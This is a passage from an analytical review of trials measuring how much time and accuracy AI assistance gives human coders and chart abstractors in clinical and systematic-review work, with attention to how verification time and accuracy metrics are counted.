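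A crossover analysis still couldn't show how the saving differs between long and short notes. Such trials assume that the difference between treatments does not depend on the period, according to *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*. But the researchers expected the benefit to depend on note length, and one period had only long notes while the other had only short ones. Giving everyone five long and five short notes in each period would have avoided the problem without extra work.

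The confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well. The analysis treats the 150 codings in each half as independent, but they come from 15 people who each did ten, and a slow coder is likely to be slow on most of them. The researchers acknowledge that this could produce false positives. Easy-ICD probably saved these coders some time, but the trial gives little reason to think that the saving disappears below a certain text length.

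Two studies from Taiwan suggest that length is at most part of the explanation. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, timed eight hospital coders with and without suggested codes. Their cases took longer than the long notes in the Easy-ICD trial, yet the median time was almost the same with suggestions (5 minutes 43 seconds) as without them (5 minutes 39 seconds). Each coder worked both with and without suggestions, but on different cases, so harder cases in the assisted part could have hidden a time saving.

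Those coders also said in a questionnaire that a case usually took them 20 to 40 minutes. Comparing the timed, assisted work with that recollection would have shown a large saving, but the timed comparison showed none.

Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding*, did find a significant time saving, with no loss of accuracy. In their 13-week randomised trial, ten certified coders used newer models in their ordinary hospital work. They put the average time to code an inpatient record in Taiwan at 22 minutes, so there was far more time to save than with a 166-word note.

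### Accuracy, and what the logs could have shown

Easy-ICD users coded 67% of the long notes correctly, compared with 62% for unaided coders. On short notes the figures were 70% and 60%. Neither difference was significant. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 11 percentage points worse with the software to 20 points better on long notes, and from 5 points worse to 26 points better on short notes. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy or a large gain.

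The difference between the groups is less of a problem for accuracy than it was for time. Group 1 became more accurate when it gained the software, and Group 2 became less accurate when it lost the software. A difference in skill alone wouldn't produce this pattern, though chance still could.

Even with suggestions, the coding of about three in ten notes didn't match the reference standard. Some mismatches may be reasonable disagreements. One senior Swedish coder set the standard, discussing difficult cases with a Norwegian colleague, whereas the protocol describes two coders who worked independently and then settled their differences.

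The published results don't include the analysis that would be most useful for judging the review, which is how often coders adopted wrong suggestions. Chomutare had planned to examine this, and the website logged every suggestion and whether the coder accepted, changed or ignored it. Without that analysis, we can't tell whether the remaining errors came from coders accepting bad suggestions or rejecting good ones. Accuracy was similar with and without the software, but suggestions could still have prevented some mistakes and caused others.

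### An accuracy score that ignores missing codes

The trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Improving Quality of ICD-10 Coding Using AI*, defines accuracy as the number of correct codes divided by the number of codes assigned. This measure doesn't count codes that should have been assigned but weren't.

In an invented example, a letter describes a patient with gallstones, acid reflux, a hiatus hernia and diverticular disease, each of which needs its own code. One coder enters codes for only the first two. Another enters all four but wrongly adds a code for a stomach ulcer.

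| Coder | Codes assigned | Correct codes | Registered accuracy | Share of the four diagnoses recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after two | 2 | 2 | 2/2 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Enters all four and one extra | 5 | 4 | 4/5 = 80% | 4/4 = 100% |

The first coder scores 100% despite leaving out half the diagnoses, which is higher than the score for the more complete record. This flaw matters more when software makes the suggestions, because people may then search less for what it missed, as Levy and colleagues found. If the software suggests only gallstones and reflux, a reviewer who accepts both without reading the rest of the letter also scores 100%.

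Dividing by the number of codes that should be in the record would account for omissions but not for wrong additions. Chen and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the two shares and falls if either is low. In the example, the first coder would score 0.67 and the second 0.89. Their coders' median F1 score rose from 0.832 to 0.922 with suggestions. The registered measure could have missed this improvement if it came from adding forgotten codes.

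The published Easy-ICD results don't appear to use the registered measure. Their denominators are 90 and 60, the numbers of notes each group coded, so "accuracy" there means the share of notes coded correctly. The researchers report one important change to their outcomes, dropping a usability survey, but not this one. They also don't explain how they scored notes that needed several codes, although participants could select more than one.

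The preprint of *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* includes a table, absent from the published version, in which recall (the share of correct codes that coders found) equals accuracy in every row. This always happens when each note has exactly one correct code, so the researchers probably scored one code per note, perhaps the main diagnosis. If so, a wrong main code counted as an error, but leaving out other codes did not.

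The same table gives a precision of 1.00 for short notes coded with Easy-ICD, even though 30% of those notes were coded incorrectly. This looks impossible, because precision normally means the share of assigned codes that are correct. The table probably averages precision only over codes in the answer key, weighted by how often they appear there, so a wrong code that isn't the answer to any of the ten notes doesn't affect the average.

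The trial did not cover omissions of codes for non-digestive diseases. Easy-ICD suggested only digestive disease codes, and the researchers told participants to consider other codes only if no digestive code was appropriate. A coder who had found an appropriate digestive code could therefore leave out the patient's diabetes and still be following the instructions.

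## When checking took almost as long as doing

Easy-ICD's users chose from a handful of codes for each note, but a reviewer in chart abstraction may have to check a dozen or more values against a single record. Two evaluations timed this kind of checking. It took nearly as long as unaided extraction in one and just as long in the other.

### Twenty-one facts from each trial report

Gates, Gates and colleagues (2021), in *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, tested ExaCT, a tool that extracts facts such as the number of participants, the dose and the main outcome from published reports of randomised trials. Systematic reviewers, who combine the results of many studies, need these facts in a table. The work closely resembles chart abstraction, although trial reports are usually much tidier than patient records. ExaCT is also older than today's language models,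 since its developers first described it in 2010.

For each of 21 fields, ExaCT shows up to five sentences that may contain the answer, with the most likely first. It highlights the relevant words when its confidence level is high enough. The reviewer then confirms or changes the answer.

Three experienced reviewers shared 75 reports about children's health. Each extracted 25 reports by hand, verified a colleague's extraction of another 25, and used ExaCT on the last 25, which they had not read before. All three worked on every report, each using a different method, so nobody was faster because they remembered it. Each reviewer also used all three methods, which avoids the Easy-ICD trial's problem of comparing different people.

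Manual extraction took a median of 16.4 minutes per report, compared with 13.8 minutes for reviewing and amending ExaCT's output. The 2.6-minute difference is about seven seconds per field.

ExaCT saved little time mostly because reviewers had to correct so many of its answers. In a typical report, it got 10 of the 21 fields fully right, about six partly right and four completely wrong. It never got the eligibility criteria fully right. Gates and colleagues say the tool helped reviewers find the relevant passage faster, but that the process otherwise often resembled manual extraction because reviewers still had to add or amend data from the text.

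They timed only the whole job, so we don't know how much of it was checking and how much was correcting. As a rough guess, suppose each of the 11 or so faulty fields took 47 seconds to fix, the average time to extract a field by hand. Corrections would then have taken 8.6 minutes, leaving about 15 seconds to check each of the 21 fields. If that is right, the checking was fairly quick, and a tool that made no mistakes could have cut the job to about five minutes.

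Some of the corrections may also be specific to ExaCT. An answer counted as only partly right if the highlighted text included irrelevant words, and a tool that only filled in a value would have no highlights to trim.

Gates and colleagues did not compare the accuracy of the assisted and manual extractions. The reviewers might have saved their 2.6 minutes by missing more errors, or they might also have produced better data.

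### How the baseline changes the saving

Systematic reviewers often have a second person verify each extraction. In this study, extracting data from the 75 reports took 21.6 hours and verifying it took 10.7 more. Reviewing ExaCT's output took 17.9 hours, which is 3.7 hours less than extraction alone and 14.4 hours less than extraction plus verification. The time saved therefore depends on whether the tool replaces only the extractor or the verifier as well.

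| Old process | New process | Hours before | Hours after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extractor | One reviewer with ExaCT | 21.6 | 17.9 | 3.7 (17%) |
| Extractor and verifier | Reviewer with ExaCT, and verifier | 32.3 | 28.6 | 3.7 (11%) |
| Extractor and verifier | One reviewer with ExaCT | 32.3 | 17.9 | 14.4 (45%) |
| Extractor and verifier | One extractor, no software | 32.3 | 21.6 | 10.7 (33%) |

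Gates and colleagues report the 17% and 45% savings. The other two rows use their totals, and the 11% figure is based on their assumption that verification would take as long as before.

The last row shows that a team could save 33% of its time without any software by no longer verifying its extractions. Dropping verification accounts for 10.7 of the 14.4 hours saved in the 45% claim, or about three-quarters. The claim is fair only if one person working with ExaCT is as reliable as two people working without it, which this study did not test. Gates and colleagues doubt that the tool could replace the first reviewer, because most of its answers needed some editing.

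A hospital where one coder handles each letter should follow the first row. A disease registry that already has two people abstract every chart could follow the third, but only after checking that the error rate doesn't rise when one of them stops abstracting.

In 2010, ExaCT's developers found that a reviewer needed an average of 7 minutes 21 seconds to check and amend a report, but they did not time anyone working by hand. Comparing that time with the 16.4 minutes in the later study would give an even larger saving, 55%, but a fair baseline has to come from the same kind of document as well as the same process. The developers had tested the tool on drug trials, where 66% of its answers were fully correct, whereas only about a quarter of the 75 later reports were about drugs.

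The original figures can also change when other papers repeat them. In *How much can we save by applying artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis?*, Abogunrin, Muir and colleagues (2025) list both ExaCT savings but give the larger as 24.4 hours instead of 14.4. They also label the task as screening abstracts, which is deciding which papers to include, when it was extracting data from papers.

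### Cancer charts: better answers in the same time

Research coordinators at cancer centres read patients' charts to work out who might be eligible for a clinical trial. This work, called prescreening, is essentially chart abstraction. Parikh's *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* summarises a randomised trial in which coordinators did it with and without software.

The trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Assessing the Performance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Augmented Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data*, lists 355 patients with colorectal or non-small-cell lung cancer. The researchers compared a coordinator working alone, the product Mendel AI working alone, and a coordinator who could see Mendel AI's extracted values. They expected the coordinator with those values to be at least about as accurate as the coordinator working alone, and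 faster.

Two or three clinicians who did not know which approach had produced each answer set the reference standard. An answer counted as correct only if it matched that standard exactly, according to another copy of the registration on Syfrah (2024).

An early analysis, *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, describes how two coordinators filled in 13 items per chart, such as the cancer's stage, previous treatment and biomarkers (tumour features, such as mutations, that help doctors choose a treatment). The researchers randomly assigned them blocks of 20 charts to review with or without the software. The early results suggested a useful time saving, but it had disappeared by the end of the trial.

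| Analysis | Accuracy, software alone | Accuracy, coordinator alone | Accuracy, coordinator with software | Minutes per chart, alone | Minutes per chart, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, 74 charts | 63.5% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 43.9 | 34.1 |
| Final | Lower than a coordinator alone | 71% | 76% | About 37 | About 37 |

The early saving of almost 10 minutes was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), so it may have been chance. If the two sets of times are comparable, more of the change came from the unaided reviews, which became about seven minutes faster, while the assisted reviews became about three minutes slower. The coordinators may have learned where to find things in the charts, so the software saved them less searching. A hospital that ran only a short pilot would have planned for a saving that didn't last.

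The gain in accuracy was statistically significant. If the final analysis used the same 13 items, five percentage points would mean about two more correct answers for every three charts. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* quotes Parikh's estimate that a busy centre could screen 10 to 20 additional patients a week as a result. The trial used old, de-identified records, so nobody has observed this increase. Using the software did not free up time for staff to review more charts, so the extra patients would have to come from charts that staff would otherwise have got wrong. Mendel.ai, which makes the software, funded the trial but had no role in its design or analysis, according to the institute.

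The software saved no time, so it failed the break-even condition. More accurate data might still justify the cost to a centre, but accuracy didn't improve for every question. Biomarker answers improved from 81% correct to 91%, while answers about ECOG performance status, a score for how well a patient copes with daily activities, got worse.

Parikh attributes the lack of time saved to staff carefully checking the software's answers instead of searching for information. He thinks this may have helped prevent over-reliance. This is plausible, but the time per chart can't confirm it. A log of which documents the coordinators opened, and for how long, would be better evidence.

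The results for individual items suggest that the coordinators did not fully redo the work. If they had worked out each patient's ECOG status again from the notes, they should have done about as well as coordinators without the software. But Parikh says they did worse where the software was badly wrong, which he attributes to automation bias. He also says that where they doubted the software and it was right, they did worse than the software would have done alone. So they took almost as long as they would have unaided, yet still accepted some wrong answers and rejected some right ones.

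TrialGPT 2.0, another tool for matching patients to trials, seems to have had the opposite effect. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) reports that it improved screening efficiency. In one part of the evaluation, covering 900 patient-trial pairings, clinicians matched the reference labels 94.0% of the time with the tool and 94.2% without it. The tool alone matched them 89.0% of the time, so the clinicians must have corrected many of its mistakes. They also made fewer serious errors with it, mistaking a highly recommended trial for a poor fit, or the reverse, in five pairings, compared with 16 when they worked alone. Judging whether a patient suits a trial is a different task from filling in 13 fields, so the two results don't contradict each other.

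### Did language models increase the saving?

Corrections seem to have taken up much of the time in the ExaCT study, and better software should need fewer of them. Several later studies that tested language models on published research papers appear to show larger time savings, but none repeated the ExaCT comparison with the same fields and documents.

The largest study is by Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*. They compared two extraction processes within six ongoing systematic reviews, covering 63 studies and 9,341 data items. In one process, a version of the language model Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, while in the other, people did everything. The assisted process saved a median of 41 minutes per study and was slightly more accurate (91.0% compared with 89.0%).

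The 41-minute saving is much closer to ExaCT's 2.6 minutes when measured per data item. Each study contained an average of 148 items, so the saving was about 17 seconds per item, compared with seven for ExaCT. This comparison is rough because the items differed and one figure is a median. If the human-only process included verification by a second person, some of the 41 minutes would come from dropping that step. Gartlehner and colleagues also found it hard to track time consistently.

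Their results are more reassuring about omissions. Missing items were the most common error in both processes, but the assisted process captured 89.4% of the data it should have found, compared with 86.5% for people alone. Reviewers evidently filled enough of the gaps in the model's output to match unaided work, or the model left few gaps to begin with. The set fields may also have helped.

In a smaller pilot, reported in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers each completed 360 extraction tasks, half of them with a model's answers. With the answers, the average time per task, which the researchers recorded themselves, fell from 113.9 seconds to 83.3, and accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. They said the output needed checking but helped them find the right part of the paper quickly, much as ExaCT's reviewers had said.

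*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in Japan with OpenAI's o3 model. Five infectious disease specialists completed 20 tasks using papers about mpox. Tasks took an average of 27.5 minutes with the model's summary and 34.5 minutes without it. After adjustment for differences between people and papers, the saving was 7.9 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster.

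That trial probably understates what such a model can do. The measured time covered five steps, including assessing the paper and proposing a clinical action, but the model helped only with the summary. It also received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, or roughly 1,500 words, while the papers averaged 3,365 words. Specialists had to find anything they wanted from the second half without its help. All the summaries counted as accurate with or without the model, so we can't tell from the trial whether the help made errors more or less likely.

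*Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports the largest percentage time saving. Extraction and human review together took under 14 minutes per study, about 22 minutes less than human extraction. The model took 27 seconds, so review accounted for nearly all of that time. The paper also cites an earlier comparison of 17 seconds for ChatGPT with 77 minutes for a reviewer to do the whole job, but the ChatGPT figure excludes the time needed to check its output.

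| Study | Unaided | Assisted | Time saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and colleagues (ExaCT) | 16.4 min per report | 13.8 min | 17% of total hours | Not compared |
| *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* | 113.9 s per task | 83.3 s | 27% | 80% unaided, 85% assisted |
| Ishikane and colleagues | 34.5 min per paper | 27.5 min | 23% after adjustment, not significant | 100% in both |
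| *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* | About 36 min per study | Under 14 min | About 61% | Model alone agreed with people on 89–91% of items |
| Gartlehner and colleagues | – | – | 41 min per study | 89% unaided, 91% assisted |

Two of the language-model studies found savings only a little above ExaCT's 17%. One had just two participants, and the other's results were consistent with no saving. The other two studies suggest a much larger effect. Models have improved since these studies, so reviewers should spend less time on corrections. They may not spend less time checking, because they still have to look at every answer if they don't know which ones are right.

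### Why reviewers end up redoing the work

These studies mainly compared people with and without software. They didn't vary the features of the work that might lead a reviewer to redo it, so most explanations are inferences from how the tools behaved.

Checking may take this long because the source link is missing. If the screen shows only a value, the reviewer has to find the passage behind it, which may be most of the original task. Comments from users of ExaCT and of the later language model support this, since both groups said the software helped by finding the passage. But ExaCT displayed source sentences for nearly every field and still saved only 17%, so links aren't enough if they often lead to the wrong place. In 28 of the 75 reports, none of the sentences it offered for eligibility criteria was relevant.

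Links also don't help when the software finds nothing. Fifty-four of the reports stated when the researchers measured a secondary outcome, but ExaCT found this in only 23. It missed the other 31, and at most 21 of its "not found" answers for that field could have been right, so a reviewer who saw "not found" had good reason to search the report again.

Having many fields per document can make this worse. A reviewer who has to read a report in full to settle one field has already done most of the work of extracting the others by hand. Suppose a reviewer using the software has to read the full text for 5% of fields, independently of one another. The chance of having to do so at least once is 66% in a document with 21 fields, compared with 5% in a document with one. This might partly explain why the research staff in Gallifant and colleagues' study, who answered questions about one kind of drug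 reaction in each note, saved far more time than Parikh's coordinators. But the software, documents and people also differed, and nobody has tested the effect of the number of fields by itself.

Low trust probably matters too, and it can be reasonable. In the early analysis of the oncology trial, the software alone got more than a third of the items wrong, so coordinators who accepted its answers unchecked would have done much worse than they did unaided. The clinicians in Levy and colleagues' study did their own searches most often where the software performed poorly. But Parikh's coordinators were also sceptical of some correct answers, and every needless search adds to the checking time without improving the record.

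Personal responsibility is the explanation with the least evidence behind it. A coder who has to answer for an entry may prefer to read the whole letter, even if the software is usually right. But Parikh's coordinators took as long with the software as without it even though they were working on old, de-identified charts, where a mistake could not keep a patient out of a trial. Beck and colleagues found that a bonus for accuracy did not change how well online workers checked figures, although a small bonus is a poor substitute for professional liability. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to give similar reviewers the same suggestions and tell only some of them that their names would appear on the finished record.

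## Studies that report tenfold savings with light checking

Parikh's coordinators took as long with software as without it, but other studies of abstraction and coding report that software makes the work at least ten times faster. Better software probably explains some of the difference, but in some of these studies people spent almost no time checking its output.

### Five pain scores for each of 26 patients

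Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, used Microsoft Copilot to extract pain scores from the notes of 26 patients who had low-dose radiotherapy for osteoarthritis. They wanted five values per patient, or 130 in total: a pain rating from 0 to 10 before treatment, at the end of treatment and at the first follow-up, plus an improvement score from 0 to 4 at the last two points. The doctors had used no standard template, so a score could appear anywhere in their notes. Copilot had to quote a passage to support each value and return "Not documented" if a value was absent or ambiguous.

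Two reviewers read the same notes without seeing Copilot's answers and resolved disagreements by discussion. Copilot matched their agreed values exactly for 72 of the 78 pain ratings (92%) and 49 of the 52 improvement scores (94%). The nine mismatches were off by at most two points on the pain scale or one category of improvement. Schwartz and colleagues class them all as minor, but in a study of how far pain fell, a two-point error could make an unchanged patient appear to have improved. Copilot also found a pain score that the reviewers had initially missed.

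Manual abstraction took 12 to 14 hours, or about 30 minutes per patient. Copilot took two to three minutes per patient, and someone then looked over the output for a few seconds. The reported increase in speed was 10- to 15-fold.

The 92% and 94% accuracy figures are for Copilot alone, because the researchers scored its answers before anyone had corrected them. The reported time, however, includes the brief check, and the results don't show what that check caught. According to the methods section, the researchers reviewed the outputs "for completeness", which someone can do just by looking for empty fields.

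### What a person can verify in a few seconds

The notes came to about 90,000 words, or roughly 3,500 per patient. At 240 words a minute, reading one patient's notes once would take about 14 minutes, though this is only an estimate because an experienced abstractor would skim. At the same speed, a reviewer could read about 20 words in five seconds, which is probably too few to cover the five quoted passages, let alone the notes they came from.

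A reviewer could spot a blank field or a pain rating of 45 in a few seconds, but not whether a rating of 4 described the treated knee or the other one, or whether a clearer score appeared later in the same note. If the reviewer read all the notes once, the assisted time would rise to about 17 minutes per patient, and the software would make the work less than twice as fast.

Even that might be generous. Two people reading 90,000 words each at this speed would need 12.5 hours between them, close to the reported total for manual work. If that total covers both reviewers, one person needed only about 15 minutes per patient, and the baseline is twice as long as it should be.

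The tenfold figure therefore measures extraction with very little review. It doesn't tell a hospital what careful review would cost.

### Eye surgery charts, with the checking timed

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) timed a more substantial check in *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)*. Their software, built on GPT-4o, extracted 16 variables from the charts of 91 patients in New York who had surgery to implant an artificial lens. The variables ranged from the date of surgery to complications that lasted more than three months. The charts averaged 64 documents per patient, some handwritten.

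In a study by Chen and colleagues, a clinician working by hand took 25.2 minutes per chart and got 82.28% of the values right. The software alone took 80 seconds and got 94.25% right. When a clinician checked the software's answers, the work took 8.8 minutes and accuracy rose to 97.07%. The clinician used chart excerpts shown beside each value to decide which parts of the chart to verify. Three clinical reviewers set the reference standard by consensus, and the researchers acknowledge that these reviewers could also have made mistakes.

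The software alone was about 19 times faster than the clinician, but only about three times faster with checking. That is still a large saving, and unlike the 19-fold figure, it comes with an accuracy score for the finished data. Checking took about 33 seconds per variable. At that rate, checking Copilot's five pain values would take under three minutes per patient, and the assisted work would be about six times faster than the manual work.

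The 8.8 minutes may be too low, however. Chen and colleagues left out the time to prepare the documents and remove names, although they expect this to add little. They also describe the clinician flagging differences between the software's values and "their chart review", which suggests that the clinician may already have reviewed the same charts by hand, which would make the check faster.

A breast cancer project reports a bigger saving on a much larger set of records. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, five surgeons needed about 1,025 hours to abstract 1,336 cases by hand, or 46 minutes per case. With a language model, two physicians needed about 96 hours for a different set of 1,734 cases, or just over three minutes per case. They spent two of their 12 working days on validation. If they worked the same hours every day, that is about 33 seconds per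 case, the same time the eye surgery clinician spent on a single variable.

### One code for each scan report

Ruhwedel, Rogasch and colleagues (2026), in *Less time Coding, more time Caring*, tested ChatGPT-5 on reports of PET/CT scans, which doctors often use to find and monitor cancer. They wrote 100 fictitious reports from standard blocks of text used at their Berlin hospital. An experienced clinician chose the most relevant ICD-10 code for each report by hand, and the team separately coded the same reports with ChatGPT's help. Both times, the coder could use search engines and the official code library.

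The two approaches gave the same full code for most reports. Where they differed, an adjudicator who didn't know which approach had produced each code preferred the ChatGPT-based one more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. ChatGPT saved a median of more than two minutes per report.

The group had presented an earlier version of the experiment at a radiology conference in 2025, with two nuclear medicine physicians as the coders. Ridley, in *ChatGPT is fast, accurate for ICD-10 coding of PET/CT exams*, reports that the assisted physician used an older model, o1, and made six errors, compared with 18 for the physician working without it. Morton, in *ChatGPT handy for ICD-10 coding of PET/CT reports*, gives a median time of 135 seconds by hand and 8 seconds with ChatGPT. The range is more revealing than the median, because manual coding took 41 to 433 seconds, depending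 on the report, while assisted coding always took 6 to 9.

Someone who read the reports before accepting a code would surely have taken longer over some than others. ChatGPT's processing may account for most of the eight seconds. In *Evaluating large language models for automated TNM staging from PET-CT reports*, which tested models on working out how far a cancer had spread, ChatGPT 5 took an average of 8.3 seconds per report to produce its answer. The task and the model were different, so this is only weak evidence that the assisted physician had little time left for checking.

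The exercise was also easier than ordinary coding because each report needed only one code, and leaving out a second diagnosis did not count as an error. Only one physician worked in each condition, so the results may partly reflect differences between the two physicians.

A harder test in the journal paper used 2,738 fictitious reports from a multilingual collection. ChatGPT-5's code exactly matched the collection's label for just over half of them. In a sample of the mismatches, an adjudicator who didn't know the source of each code preferred ChatGPT's more often than the collection's. Many of the apparent errors may have been faults in the labels, but a reviewer would have to read the report to tell. The team had no manual coding times for this collection.

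| Study | By hand | With software | Who checked | What they could see | Was checking time counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues | About 30 min per patient | 2–3 min plus a few seconds | The research team | Values and quoted passages | Yes, but it was only a few seconds |
| Chen and colleagues, eye surgery | 25.2 min per chart | 8.8 min | A clinician | Values, excerpts and the chart | Yes |
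| *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* | About 46 min per case | About 3.3 min | Two physicians | Data outside the live record system | Yes, two of 12 days |
| Ruhwedel and colleagues, conference version | 135 s per report | 8 s | One physician | The report and ChatGPT's code | Not separately |

### When light checking is reasonable

These savings may be worth having even with light checking if the software is already more accurate than the person it replaces. On the eye surgery figures, a clinician working by hand would get about 2.8 of the 16 values in each chart wrong, and the software about 0.9. A hospital that accepted the software's answers unread would have more accurate data than before and save 25 minutes of a clinician's time per chart.

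Careful checking would reduce the errors further, to about 0.5 per chart, but at 8.8 minutes per chart it would take about 20 minutes of clinician time to remove each error. The clinician might do more good by seeing patients. Checking can also do harm, since Parikh's coordinators rejected some correct answers.

Other studies also suggest that human extraction is less accurate than it may seem. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, a model extracted 14 items from each of 40 invented letters in 3.7 minutes with 99.5% accuracy, while a person took 133.8 minutes and reached 98.0%. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, reviewers found that about 7.5% of the routinely entered values in the test data didn't match the reviewed ones. A hospital that never rereads its coders' work can't easily justify rereading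 all of the software's, unless the software's mistakes are worse.

Average accuracy can hide a high rate of missed cases. In the eye surgery study, the software was 95% accurate at recording whether a patient had lasting inflammation at the front of the eye, yet it missed 27% of the patients who did. Both figures can be true because most patients didn't have the inflammation, and correctly recording its absence counted toward accuracy. Light checking is unlikely to catch the missed cases because they come with no excerpt to review.

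Clinicians working by hand were only 79% accurate on complications, compared with 93% for the software, so they may have missed even more complications than the software did. Chen and colleagues don't give the clinicians' miss rate for each complication, which is needed to check this.

It also needs many more serious cases. The 95% accuracy for inflammation is consistent with four wrong answers among 81 patients. If so, at most about 15 patients had the condition, which is too few to estimate a miss rate reliably. The absence of major errors among Copilot's 130 pain values is also weak evidence that such errors are rare. As a rule of thumb, when a sample of n values contains no major errors, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3/n. For 130 values, that is 2.3%, or 230 major errors in a registry of 10,000 values. The real uncertainty is larger, because the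 values came from only 26 patients and errors may cluster in particular charts.

By the same rule, to show that software misses fewer than 1% of cases of a complication, researchers would need about 300 patients who had it, with none missed. If one patient in 50 has the complication, a random sample would need about 15,000 charts. Researchers could review far fewer by choosing patients known to have had it, as long as they didn't find those patients through the software or through codes that omit the same cases.

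The hospital would also need to know whether the errors repeat. Software can misread the same phrase in every chart, whereas a tired abstractor's slips may be scattered across a registry. Chen and colleagues found that their software sometimes took the date of a procedure that was scheduled but never performed. If one clinic often reschedules operations, that mistake could distort all its results while barely changing the overall accuracy. To justify light checking, the hospital would need miss rates for people and software on the same serious conditions, broken down by clinic and type of note, and would have to measure them again whenever the model changed.

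## Source-linked review of a bowel disease database

Much of the work in chart abstraction is finding the right passage, so a link to that passage should let a reviewer check a value without rereading the record. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York. Reviewers filled in a research database much faster, and matched the reference standard more often, when they corrected a language model's source-linked answers. But the results don't show how many of the model's mistakes the reviewers accepted, and the software didn't display anything the model had missed.

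### About 30 fields and 279 notes per patient

Junior doctors at Mount Sinai had built the database by hand to track how often people with inflammatory bowel disease develop bowel cancer or dysplasia (abnormal cells that can become cancer). Neuse and colleagues rebuilt part of it with software. They used 150 patients to develop the model's instructions and drew 38 others at random for testing, after leaving out the longest and shortest records.

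The model was MedGemma 3, an open medical model from Google, which ran on the hospital's own computers. It read the notes in batches. For each field value it found, it also returned a supporting quotation and identified the source note. Fixed rules then merged the answers from different batches. The reviewer saw the merged value beside a timeline of notes and could open the full note, with the quoted passage highlighted, in one click.

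Two residents, a fellow, and a medical student each reviewed 10 patients by hand and 10 with the model. The median time per patient was 9.4 minutes by hand and 3.6 minutes with the model. Neuse and colleagues estimated the typical saving at 5.3 minutes (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 6.5).

A typical record in the test had 279 notes of about 1,480 characters each, or roughly 70,000 words in total. Reading all of it at 240 words a minute would take nearly five hours, so the reviewers who worked by hand can't have read more than a small part in nine minutes. They must have gone to the notes most likely to contain the answer and stopped when they found one. They were also quick compared with the clinician in the eye surgery study, who took 25 minutes to fill in 16 fields. Reviewers who took longer would probably have made fewer mistakes. If so, the study understates the time software could save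 and overstates the gain in accuracy.

### The fields that were slow to search for

The time saved varied widely between fields. The median time for the date of diagnosis fell from 65 seconds to 13, and for earlier dysplasia in the colon it fell from 28 seconds to 8. Only these two differences remained significant after correction for testing 30 fields. Smoking history, type of bowel disease and appendectomy history showed no significant difference.

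Differences in search time would explain this. A patient may have been diagnosed decades ago, and the date could be in any of several hundred notes, some of them vague or contradictory. Smoking status and disease type probably appear in most clinic letters, so a reviewer can find them quickly without a link. In terms of the break-even condition, checking takes a similar time for both kinds of field, but doing the task unaided takes much longer for the date, so a link saves a long search there and very little time on the other fields.

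The times for single fields are less reliable than they seem, however, because reviewers filled in the fields in a fixed order, starting with general ones. Someone working by hand may have got to know the record while filling in the first few fields and noticed, for example, the patient's smoking status while looking for the date of diagnosis. The times for earlier fields would then include some of the work for later ones.

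The two fields with clear savings account for only about 72 seconds of the 5.3 minutes saved. The remaining four minutes or so average about nine seconds for each of the other 28 fields. This estimate is rough, because medians don't add up exactly and some fields apply only to some patients, but it suggests that the model saved a little time on many fields where the study was too small to confirm a difference.

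### Why 89% minus 69% is not the reviewers' contribution

Reviewers working by hand matched the reference standard on 142 of 207 answers (68%), and reviewers using the model matched it on 185 of 207 (89%). Mismatches fell by about two-thirds, from 65 to 22. The paper gives two confidence intervals for the gain, 10 to 32 percentage points in the text and 7.5 to 31.5 in a figure caption. Both exclude zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

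With 40 reviews in each condition, 207 answers is about five per patient, while the times cover about 30 fields. Neuse and colleagues left out fields with fewer than four values in the test data because estimates from so few would be unstable. That is statistically sound, but a cancer surveillance database exists largely to record uncommon findings, and the accuracy figure is least informative about those.

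The model alone scored 69.3% and the reviewed answers scored 89%, but the two scores cover different sets of fields, so the 20-point difference doesn't measure what the reviewers added. The 207 reviewed answers include perianal disease, which was not among the 12 fields in the model's average. That average also counts three fields as 0% because the model found no values for them. On the other nine, the model averaged about 92%, which would suggest that the reviewers made the data slightly worse, but this comparison is invalid for the same reason. To measure what the reviewers added, Neuse and colleagues would have to score the model's own values for the same 207 answers.

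The paper doesn't report how often reviewers accepted a wrong value, and this can't be calculated from the 22 remaining mismatches. There would be 22 errors left if the model got 30 of the 207 answers wrong and reviewers corrected eight (a detection rate of 27%), or if it got 70 wrong and they corrected 48 (69%). Reviewers may also have caused some of the 22 mismatches by changing correct values.

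The closest figure is for invented values. The model gave a value where the reference standard had none in 13 of 1,063 cases (1.2%). The 1,063 cases appear to include every field for every patient, even those where the reference had a value and this mistake was impossible, so the rate among fields that should have been blank must be higher. The paper doesn't say how many of the 13 the reviewers would have removed.

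The median assisted review works out to about seven seconds per field, enough time to read about 28 words. A reviewer could read a short quotation in that time, but not much of the surrounding note.

### Passages compared with explanations

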